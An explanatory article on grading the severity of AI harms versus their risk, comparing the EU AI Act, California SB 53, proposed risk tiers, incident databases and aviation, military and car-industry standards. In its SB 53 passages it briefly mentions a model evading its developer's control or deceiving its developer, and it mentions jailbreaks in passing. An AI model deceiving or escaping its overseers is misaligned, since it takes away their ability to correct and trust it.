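# Severity levels for AI-related harms, and how severity differs from risk

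## What severity, likelihood and risk mean

A severity level is a step on a scale of how bad a harm is if it happens. Public authorities, AI companies and the maintainers of AI incident databases use these levels to sort harms as different as a chatbot's bad advice to one patient and a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Risk levels often have the same names ("high", "critical", "catastrophic"), but they also depend on how likely the harm is. Someone who mistakes a risk level for a severity level may think a rare disaster would be minor, when its risk level is low only because it is unlikely.

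Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering and product safety, where people have disagreed about it for decades. Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, appointed a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee gave up after four years and advised authors to each choose a definition and explain it clearly.

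### The terms, on an icy doorstep

Ice on a front step is a hazard, a potential source of harm, even if nobody comes to the door. If the postman slips on it and breaks his wrist, the fall is the incident and the fracture is the harm. If he slips but catches the railing, that is a near miss.

Harm means damage to people, property, the environment, rights or institutions. Older safety work defines it more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards, limits harm to health, property and the environment. This definition is too narrow for AI, because software that wrongly denies people welfare benefits can violate their rights without injuring anyone. Perset and Aranda's OECD paper, *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), also includes human rights violations and the disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI incident is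 an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to any of these harms.

Severity is how bad a harm is, given that it happens. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the magnitude of the damage or harm. If someone slips on an icy step, a broken wrist is worse than a bruise and not as bad as a fractured skull, whether the step ices over every night or once in ten years.

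Likelihood is the probability or frequency of the harm over a stated period or number of uses. A postman can't interpret a "one in a hundred" chance of falling on ice without knowing whether it means per winter or per delivery. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reserves "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. A post office might have records of falls on ice from which to estimate a frequency. Any likelihood given for an AI-assisted pandemic is a degree of belief, because there are no records of one. Kaplan and Garrick still considered such estimates usable, arguing that when data are scarce, probability is all there is to use.

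Severity and likelihood can change independently. Grit on an icy step makes a fall less likely, but someone who falls anyway can be hurt just as badly. A flight of stone stairs below the step makes a fall more severe without making it more likely. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, whose explosion poses a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. The risk is greater because the explosion would be more severe, even though it is no more likely.

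Risk combines severity and likelihood. One way to express it as a single number is expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's likelihood multiplied by its amount of harm. Suppose that over a winter a postman has a 1 in 10 chance of a bruise that makes him miss one day of work, and a 1 in 100 chance of a broken wrist that makes him miss 40. The expected harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 40, or half a working day. The broken wrist accounts for four-fifths of that, though it is ten times less likely than the bruise. The half day is an average over the possible outcomes, in which he misses no work, one day or 40 days.

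### How law and standards define risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk in Article 3(2) as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The 2014 ISO/IEC guide words its definition almost identically. This language comes from product safety, and the AI Act applies it to harms, such as discrimination, that product safety seldom had to grade.

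The guide also breaks probability into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the doorstep example, these would be how often people use the step, how often they slip, and whether there is a railing to grab. The last part fits a little awkwardly under probability, because a measure that limits a harm usually makes it less severe.

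The best-known general standard for managing risk, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. The definition does not use the word "harm". A note to it describes risk as usually expressed through sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. But the standard concerns risks that organisations face, so a company that follows it strictly could grade an injury to strangers by what the injury costs the company.

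Perset and Aranda, writing for the OECD, define risk much as the AI Act does, as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. But they use "hazard" more broadly than the older standards. They define an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and they count near misses as hazards. In the ISO/IEC sense only the ice is a hazard, but in the OECD sense the slip that ended at the railing is one too. Anyone comparing two incident databases has to check which meaning the compilers used. Keeping "hazard" for the source and "near miss" for the event is clearer.

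None of these definitions specifies how to combine severity and likelihood. "Combination" could mean multiplying them, putting them on the two axes of a table, or reporting both.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick gave the most influential answer. To ask about the risk of some course of action, they argued, is to ask three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? One answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), made up of a scenario, its probability and a measure of its damage. Kaplan's later illustration was a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% and, as consequences, a $100,000 loss, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. The risk is the whole collection of such triplets:

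R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick propose defining a hazard as the list of scenarios with their damage (x) but without their probabilities (p). A severity scale grades x, so using it requires knowing the scenario but not its probability.

An analyst can plot the set by sorting the scenarios from least to most damaging and adding up the probabilities from the worst one backwards. The resulting curve shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. If the postman could suffer a bruise or a fracture this winter, but not both, his chance of at least a bruise is 11% and of at least a fracture is 1%. Expected harm is the mean of the distribution this curve describes. Kaplan and Garrick deny that this mean is the risk. They write that a single number is "not a big enough concept", and that even one curve is not enough, because the analyst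 is unsure of the probabilities and ought to draw a family of curves. They call the popular formula "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability and consequence".

Multiplying probability by damage loses information. The product doesn't show which scenarios went into it, or whether it came from a high probability and a small amount of damage or the reverse. Someone must first convert different kinds of damage to one unit, which means deciding, for example, how many dollars offset two injuries. The product also omits the analyst's uncertainty, and it may omit scenarios nobody thought of, for which Kaplan and Garrick add a residual "other" category with its own probability.

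The set of triplets also has a drawback because it does not rank one risk against another. A regulator with forty risks and money to address five needs a ranking. Expected harm provides one, which is much of its appeal.

### Two ways to expect one death

Two invented cases show most clearly how much the ranking can hide. One activity has a 10% chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people. Another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a catastrophe that kills a million.

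| | Frequent accident | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one event in a century | over 99.99% | about 0.01% |

The two have the same expected harm because one is 100,000 times more severe than the other and 100,000 times less likely.

One death a year describes the frequent accident fairly well. A century brings about ten accidents and a hundred deaths, and a safety office can compare its estimate with the record. The same figure doesn't match anything people will experience from the rare catastrophe, which kills nobody in 9,999 centuries out of 10,000 and a million people or more in the remaining one. In their glossary, Aven and colleagues say more generally that expected consequences are informative for large populations and for individual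 risk, "but not otherwise".

The estimates can also be wrong in different ways. If the true likelihood of the catastrophe is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the expected toll rises from one death a year to ten, and records of past years could not reveal the mistake. The severity figure does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is, but it is still uncertain because nobody knows in advance exactly how many people a pandemic would kill if one happened.

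### Who needs severity by itself

When a system fails, incident responders have to judge how severe the failure is and whom to alert. Its likelihood no longer matters to them because the failure has already happened.

Legislators need the concept of severity because they write it into their rules. In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarizes the AI Act's approach as stricter regulation for higher risk. Applying that principle requires a way to grade severity, which is one of the two components of risk. Yet the 68 definitions in the 2024 text of Article 3 did not include "harm" or "severity". The article did define "serious incident", but that definition sets a single threshold rather than a scale. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standard scales with graded steps, such as 0 to 10 deaths and then 11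 to 100.

A developer has to choose safeguards before release, when any estimate of how likely a new kind of misuse is may be little better than a guess. Staff can still work out what the misuse would do if it succeeded, and base the safeguards on that. Insurers use expected harm to work out roughly what premium to charge, but they also have to stay solvent after paying a claim. If an insurer charged the same fair premium for both activities in the table, paying for the frequent accident would take about ten years' income from that policy, while paying for the catastrophe would take a million years' income.

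### Levels are ranks

Severity levels are usually numbered, but most severity scales are ordinal, which means the numbers give the order of the levels and not the distances between them. Arithmetic on those numbers is therefore not justified. Open Measure's *Ordinal Scale (Dictionary Entry)* reprints a 1946 passage in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens described such scales, with the hardness of minerals as his classic example. Any relabelling that keeps the order leaves an ordinal scale intact, so a severity scale numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 holds the same information as one numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 50.

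Relabelling the levels can change which system has the higher mean severity. Suppose one AI system has three incidents at level 3, and another has incidents at levels 1, 2 and 5. The first has the higher mean, 3 against about 2.7. Renaming level 5 as level 50 raises the second system's mean to about 17.7, above the first's, although the incidents are the same. The medians remain 3 and 2. Stevens therefore allowed medians and percentiles for ordinal data but held that means were, strictly speaking, improper. Statisticians have argued ever since about how strict to be, but the objection is strong for severity scales because the steps between levels are often very uneven.

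*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has a six-level scale with deliberately uneven steps. It sets the top of each level by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers. Before rounding, the lowest level's ceiling is 21 deaths. The next three ceilings are 714, 39,270 and about 3.5 million deaths, which are 34, 55 and 89 times the ceiling before. The paper's examples range from a bad multi-car crash to a third world war.

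Researchers treat severity ratings differently. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates harms from 0 to 5, and treats those ratings as ordinal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to judge 24 AI risks over five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then averaged the ratings. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million.

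Three of the risks had the same mean severity, 3.49, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to race. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may be partly noise, but readers can see it only because Saeri and colleagues published the full distributions as well as the means. Each expert spread probability across the five severity levels, so the 3.49 already includes likelihood and is a measure of risk, although it is called a severity.

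## How to tell whether a scheme grades severity or risk

A scale's name is poor evidence of what it measures, as the "severity" averages from Saeri and colleagues showed. Some "risk" levels also leave out likelihood. The definitions of the levels are better evidence, and four questions about them are usually enough to tell whether a scheme grades severity or risk.

### Four questions

1. Does the level change if only the likelihood of the harm changes?
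2. Can someone assign the level after the event, from what happened?
3. Does a safeguard that only makes the harm rarer lower the level?
4. Does the label describe an outcome, a use or an ability of the model?

For a pure severity scale, the answers are no, yes, no and "an outcome". For a pure risk scale, they are yes, no, yes and "an outcome together with its likelihood". Any other pattern means the scheme mixes the two or grades something else.

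Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay invoices, and the agent occasionally pays a fraudster. Having a clerk check every second payment makes wrong payments rarer, while capping each payment at $1,000 makes them smaller. On a scale that grades severity, only the cap can lower the level. If the clerk's checks lower it too, the scale grades risk, even if it is called a severity scale. Asking about safeguards partly repeats the question about likelihood, but it is still useful because a scheme can leave likelihood out of its definitions and still assign a lower level when filters or reviewers are in place.

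Once the agent has sent $900 to a fraudster, the bank can grade the severity of the loss. It may also revise its estimate of how often this will happen, but that estimate concerns future payments.

Asking what the labels describe identifies schemes that measure neither likelihood nor harm. For example, the class of a driving licence (car, lorry or bus) stays the same when crashes become rarer, but it describes which vehicles a person may drive, not how bad a crash was.

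EU product safety law uses separate scales for severity and risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how national authorities should rate dangerous products. They first give the harm one of four severity levels, based on how far the victim can recover. Level 1 is an injury treatable with first aid, and level 4 is one that is or could be fatal. They then estimate the probability of the harm over the product's lifetime and look up the risk level in a grid: low, medium, high or serious. A life-threatening harm is severity 4 whatever its probability, but its risk level is serious only if the probability is above 1 in 10,000, and falls in steps to low at 1 in a million. A minor injury with a probability above 50% and a fatal injury with a probability of 1 in 50,000 are both rated "high" risk.

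### Five AI schemes

Two of the five schemes compared here are laws. The EU AI Act has four risk tiers, and the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, has a single category called "catastrophic risk". The third scheme is *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that grew out of an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The fourth is the set of capability thresholds used by AI developers, which are levels of model ability at which they commit to added safeguards. The fifth, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, rates harms that people have already reported.

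| Scheme | Changes if only likelihood changes? | Can be assigned from what happened? | Lowered by a safeguard that only makes harm rarer? | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT harm scale | No | Yes | No | An outcome |
| Oxford Martin risk tiers | Yes | No | Yes | The expected harm from a system |
| AI Act tiers | No, once the list of uses is fixed | No | No | A use |
| Capability thresholds | No | No | No | A model's ability |
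| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | Only at one cutoff | Only the harm part | Only if the risk stops being "foreseeable and material" | An outcome, its cause and its likelihood |

The MIT scale is the one clear severity scale, because no step requires a probability. It covers the events in the AI Incident Database, which relies on voluntary submissions. A language model run by the company Arcola AI reads the reports and gives each incident one of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. Because the scale rates single incidents, it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the lowest level can mean mild harm or an incomplete report.

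An older scale on the AI Incident Database website also covers harm that "nearly occurred". It rates an event that almost killed a few people as "severe", the same as one that did kill them. It is still a severity scale, because the rater imagines an outcome without estimating how likely it was. However, a count of "severe" incidents on this scale can include events in which nobody was hurt.

Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers as "categories based on expected harm". In their example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. Only the probabilities differ between the two pairs.

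The example also limits how bad the "serious" harm can be. Suppose the insignificant harm counts as one unit and any expected harm above 0.9 units is unacceptable, so that the 85% chance is acceptable and the 95% chance is not. To fit the example, the serious harm must then count as more than 18 units and at most 90. If it counted as 1,000 units, a 1% chance of it would be 10 units of expected harm, far above the cutoff. So if the tiers follow expected harm, "serious" can't mean a mass-casualty disaster here.

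Safeguards lower these tiers by design. A system can also move up a tier without any change to the software. For example, Caputo and colleagues would reassess a released model if someone found a new jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals. The jailbreak would make the worst harm the model could help cause more likely, but no more severe.

They would use expected harm only where someone can put numbers on a risk. Where nobody can, they would build the tiers from scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that happens in full and lower tiers for one that happens in part. That is close to a severity scale. Where scenarios don't work either, they would base the tiers on the model's capabilities. The third tier for cyberattacks and the third tier for loss of control of an AI system could therefore measure different things, and someone comparing them would need to know how each was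 set.

The AI Act's tiers are harder to classify because the Act defines risk by probability and severity but sorts systems by use. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page describes the tiers as covering "specific uses of AI". The top tier contains banned practices, of which the European Commission now lists nine, including social scoring. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and scoring people for loans. Chatbots and generated images are subject to disclosure requirements, and everything else, including spam filters, has no new rules.

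For most stand-alone systems, the risk tier under the EU AI Act depends on the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" is whether that purpose includes a use on the Act's list. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk tier, even if the reviewer catches most of its mistakes, because human oversight is one of the tier's requirements.

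The European Commission's *Article 6* page shows an exemption for listed systems that pose no "significant risk of harm". A provider can use it only if the system's task fits one of four descriptions, such as a narrow procedural task, and never if the system profiles people, so the exemption is less of a risk test than its wording suggests. A European Parliament draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, would have defined "significant risk" by factors including severity, intensity, probability and duration, but the enacted Act has no such definition.

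Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider could therefore change the system's tier by rewriting the manual and sales pages, without changing the software. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid the high-risk tier if the advertising still promoted high-risk uses.

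Likelihood matters at an earlier stage, when legislators decide which uses to list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page, the Commission can add a use only if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. After that, every system with a listed purpose starts in the same tier, however often it fails.

The MIT tracker gives each incident both a severity rating and an AI Act risk level, and the two can differ widely. If a chatbot's advice contributes to someone's death, the harm is grave, but an ordinary chatbot belongs in the tier that carries disclosure duties. A recruitment tool is high-risk even when the harm is much smaller, such as one applicant being wrongly rejected. The tier depends only on the system's purpose, even when an analyst looks it up after the incident.

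Capability thresholds also ignore likelihood, because they concern what a model can do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Caputo and colleagues describe one kind of test that measures how much better people can make dangerous biological agents with a model than with an internet search. The result doesn't depend on how many people want to make such agents. It also doesn't depend on a filter that blocks their requests, unless the testers leave the filter on, in which case they are measuring the product as sold rather than what the model can do.

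A capability level is also not a severity level, because a model above the threshold can cause a trivial incident and a much weaker one can contribute to a death. Greater capability can make an attack both larger and more likely to succeed, so a threshold gives some evidence about severity and likelihood but doesn't measure either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks, but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

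SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" combines a minimum severity with a condition on likelihood. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and the risk of this must be "foreseeable and material". A safeguard that makes the harm rarer doesn't change the category until the risk stops being foreseeable or material, and the definition gives no number for that point.

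The law also requires one of three causes: the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Sixty patient deaths from a model's wrong dosage advice would exceed the floor but would not fit the definition unless one of these causes applied.

SB 53's related term, "critical safety incident", is even less of a severity level. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a loss of control that injures one person. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody is harmed. This makes sense for a law meant to provide early warnings, but a yearly count of such incidents would be a poor measure of how much harm AI had done.

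### What the confusions cost

A risk grade can hide rare catastrophes. In the EU's product grid, a 1 in 2 million chance of a fatal injury and a 1 in 200 chance of an injury that needs only first aid are both "low" risks. This is defensible for a toaster, but the top severity level has no upper limit. If an AI regulator borrowed the grid, a 1 in 2 million chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing a million would both be "low", although the expected deaths differ by a factor of a million. A health official deciding how much antiviral medicine to stock could not use the risk level to distinguish between them.

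Tiers based on expected harm would separate those two cases. They would still put the frequent accident and the rare catastrophe from the previous section's table in the same tier, because each causes one expected death a year.

Mistaking risk for severity can also make it seem that a safeguard has made a harm milder. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. Assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they put only five above 10%. Detailed results from the research group MIT FutureTech show that safeguards could move some of an expert's 100 points of probability from one level of harm to another, but each level was equally severe in both scenarios.

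An average hides the difference between severity and likelihood. Suppose an expert gives 20 points to level 5 and 80 to level 1, for a mean of 1.8. With safeguards, the expert moves 15 points from level 5 to level 1, and the mean falls to 1.2. If the report calls this mean "severity", readers will conclude that a level 5 disaster would do less damage, when it has only become less likely.

The mistake matters most when a safeguard fails. Caputo and colleagues point out that attackers can currently remove or bypass safeguards, and conclude that some extremely capable systems may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever protections they have. A company that recorded only the lower level, after safeguards, would have no record of the harm those safeguards were meant to prevent. It can avoid this by recording severity separately and recording risk both with and without the safeguards.

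Schemes can also use the same words differently. EU product law and the AI Act define risk in almost the same terms (the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* page gives the product-law definition). But a product authority looks up "high" in a grid, while a company checks lists of products and uses to find out whether its AI system is "high-risk". An AI system that acts as a safety component in a toy is high-risk under the AI Act if the toy must pass an outside safety assessment. An official might still correctly rate a defect later found in that toy as a low risk.

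The meaning of "catastrophic" varies even more. In SB 53 it can mean 51 serious injuries, while for physical harm in the experts' survey it meant over a million deaths. A California official who applied the state's definition to the survey's 10% would badly underestimate the harm the experts feared.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that the two states' laws define "catastrophic risk" identically. In the EU, by contrast, the Council calls the tier for chatbots "limited risk", while the Commission calls the same tier "transparency risk". The Commission's name is clearer, because "limited" suggests that nothing very bad can happen.

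### Expected harm or severity as the basis for tiers

Whether tiers should follow expected harm or severity depends mainly on how well people can estimate the likelihood of harm. Expected harm is the better basis if the estimate is good enough to place a system within about one tier. Otherwise, severity is better, as long as the rules exclude scenarios that are merely conceivable.

The main advantage of expected harm is that it allows comparison. A company can measure the risks of a cyberattack and a chemical attack in the same unit and see how much a safeguard reduces each. Caputo and colleagues imagine a safeguard that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model. A company could compare this safeguard with other ways of bringing the system down a tier. Expected harms can also be added. If two developers' systems each cause an expected 0.3 deaths a year, and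 the risks don't interact, the expected total is 0.6 deaths a year. The severity levels of two level 4 systems can't be added this way. Caputo and colleagues stress the ability to add risks because society bears the combined risk from all the companies.

Ranking harms by severity alone can also misdirect money. Suppose $1 million would either halve the likelihood of the frequent accident or cut the likelihood of the rare catastrophe by a tenth. Spending it on the accident would save an average of 0.5 lives a year, against 0.1 for the catastrophe, but a regulator who always started with the highest severity level would choose the catastrophe. It is also possible to imagine some way that almost any general-purpose model could lead to disaster, so a scheme that graded models by the worst imaginable outcome would put nearly all of them in the top tier.

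These calculations need numbers that can be very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and its yearly probability is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is then between 0.1 and 100 deaths a year. If each tier covers a tenfold range, the system could belong in any of three. Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates have "unacceptably large error bars". They propose safety buffers, which are margins that keep borderline systems out of lower tiers and are wider where measurement is poorer. With this much uncertainty, a buffer would put the system in the highest of the three tiers. The tier would then depend mostly on the death toll and the highest probability anyone could defend, so the scheme would come close to grading by severity.

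The amount of harm can be just as hard to express in numbers. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act has no numeric threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion into privacy. Caputo and colleagues also consider damage to fundamental rights inherently qualitative. They think expected harm suits cybersecurity better, because there is a long record of attacks, many victims already report them, and smaller harms from AI will probably come before larger ones. Cybersecurity is a reasonable place to start, though a record of small attacks is weaker evidence about the largest ones.

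The best argument for grading severity is that people often have to decide before they can estimate a probability. Teichmann reads the AI Act's bans as an application of the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid an action that may cause severe harm when scientific certainty is lacking. Even the EU's product regulation lets authorities bypass its grid and presume a serious risk without an individual assessment. They can do this if the probable harm is at one of the top two severity levels and consumers either can't reasonably protect themselves or haven't had adequate warning. The harm must still be "probable", but authorities don't have to calculate its likelihood.

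Ignoring likelihood altogether has drawbacks, however. Caputo and colleagues point to the benefits people lose when a useful system stays off the market, although they think those benefits are even harder to measure than the risks. EU law also requires proportionality, which means that rules may not go further than their aims require. SB 53's "foreseeable and material" standard is a workable compromise because it excludes far-fetched scenarios without requiring a numerical estimate, although two developers can read "material" differently.

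Irreversible losses are another reason to grade by severity. Averages suit an insurer with thousands of policies because profits in good years cover losses in bad ones, but no later good years could make up for human extinction. A defender of expected harm can answer that irreversible losses should get extra weight in the sum. That works mathematically, but someone has to choose the weight, and readers who see only the final figure can't tell what it was. A separate severity level at least lets them see how bad the outcome would be before any weighting.

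Emergency planners need to know how severe a disaster would be because severity determines the size of the response. They also need to know how likely each disaster is so they can decide which ones to prepare for, since no city can prepare for all of them. But multiplying severity by likelihood gives the wrong size for the response. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that injures 10,000 people, the expected number of injured is 100, but the actual number would be either 10,000 or zero, so a hospital that set aside 100 beds would have prepared for neither outcome.

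## How aviation, defence and car makers grade severity before an accident

Engineers who design aircraft, weapons and cars also need both severity and likelihood, but they start by grading how bad a failure would be. That grade determines how rare they must make the failure, or how much care they must take with the part that could fail. Likelihood becomes a design target, so they don't have to forecast it before starting work.

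Grading severity before probability suits the early stages of a project, when the machine is still being designed. According to *MIL-STD-882C*, a 1993 US Department of Defense safety standard, engineers generally can't quantify a hazard's probability that early. Ranking hazards by severity alone is usually enough until engineers have tried to eliminate them through design.

### Airliners

The rule for large passenger aircraft is the clearest example. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes one accepted way to meet it. Engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions, such as braking or cabin pressure, stopped or went wrong. They put each resulting "failure condition" in one of five classes, which determines the highest average probability the regulator will normally accept for it.

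| Class | Typical effects | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
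| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The FAA has harmonized these terms with those of EASA, the European regulator, whose rules for large aircraft are known as CS-25. The maximum permitted probability falls by a factor of a hundred with each class above minor. The figure for minor failures is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to prove that they meet it.

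Suppose engineers rate the loss of a cockpit display as major, then discover that pilots could not land safely in cloud without it. The FAA normally classes any failure that prevents a safe landing as catastrophic, so the permitted probability of losing the display falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The display is as reliable as before, but the engineers probably have to add a backup.

The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so in effect a hazardous failure can kill at most one person. A crash that kills two people and one that kills 300 are both catastrophic. This works because the number of seats limits how many people on board can die. The lower classes grade lost protection as well as harm. A major failure may hurt nobody and only add to the crew's workload or reduce a safety margin, which makes a later accident more likely.

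### Where one in a billion comes from

The strictest figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Proving this by analyzing every hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one per billion flight hours.

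The number of conditions, a hundred, was assumed for convenience, and the limit depends on it. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, all at the limit, their combined rate would be one per million hours, the same as the rate for accidents of every cause that the authority started from. The limit has nevertheless spread to aircraft very unlike Concorde. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same arithmetic and describes EASA's plan to apply the limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

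A failure condition limited to once per billion flight hours could still occur during a fleet's lifetime. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. The FAA has kept these figures because aircraft designed with them, together with other safeguards, have had an acceptable record. It does not treat them as accident-rate goals.

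Engineers calculate such a low failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. If the main system fails once in a million hours, and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours. Flight testing could not confirm this rate. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without one. That would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

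Multiplying the probabilities of two failures is valid only if the failures are independent. A fluid leak or maintenance error that disables both systems makes the real probability of losing both far higher, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. This requirement depends on severity alone, so it protects passengers even if the probability estimates are wrong.

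### Military equipment

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) covers a wider range of harms, with separate severity criteria for injury, environmental damage and financial loss. It applies to everything from ammunition to software. Category 1 is the most severe, whereas most AI scales give the worst harms the highest number.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
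|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

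An accident has to meet only one of a category's criteria, so a fatal fall and the loss of a $10 million drone are both category 1. The top category has no upper limit and also includes the loss of a $500 million ship, so putting a death there doesn't value a life at $10 million. The injury criteria also create an odd jump, because an accident that puts two people in hospital without disabling them is marginal, while the same injuries to a third person would make it critical.

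Likelihood has its own scale, from A (frequent) to F (eliminated). In the standard's example, "frequent" means a probability of at least 10%, "probable" 1% to 10%, "occasional" 0.1% to 1%, "remote" 1 in a million to 0.1%, and "improbable" less than 1 in a million. Users of the scale must state what the probability is measured over, such as the life of one truck or the firing of one missile. Level F applies only if the hazard has been removed entirely, which training, warning signs and protective equipment cannot do.

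A grid combines the two scales into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The Department of Defense sets no permitted probability for each severity category, but its grid similarly requires more severe hazards to be less probable if they are to be rated below high. On the example figures, a catastrophic hazard is rated below high only if its probability is below 1 in 1,000. For a critical hazard the limit is 1 in 100, and a marginal hazard is never rated high. A catastrophic hazard is rated at least medium unless engineers eliminate it, whereas the EU's grid for consumer products rates a potentially fatal defect as low risk if it is improbable enough.

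The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, is still changing. A GlobalSpec catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a revised text as current, and DeLuca (2024) reported 62 gaps that a later edition could address. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues that the military standard gives little detail on which countermeasures suit each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's ISO 26262.

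### Cars

Car makers can't assume a trained crew, and the same fault can be harmless in a car park and deadly on a motorway. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, therefore has engineers rate each fault in a particular driving situation. In the 2018 edition they give three separate ratings:

| | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
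|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (not used) | More than 10% of driving time | (not used) |

Each rating also has a zero, for example when nobody would be injured, and a zero means that the fault needs no special safety level. Otherwise, the engineers look up an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, with D the strictest. QM, for "quality management", means that the maker's ordinary quality controls are enough. These are the levels for the highest severity, S3:

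| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
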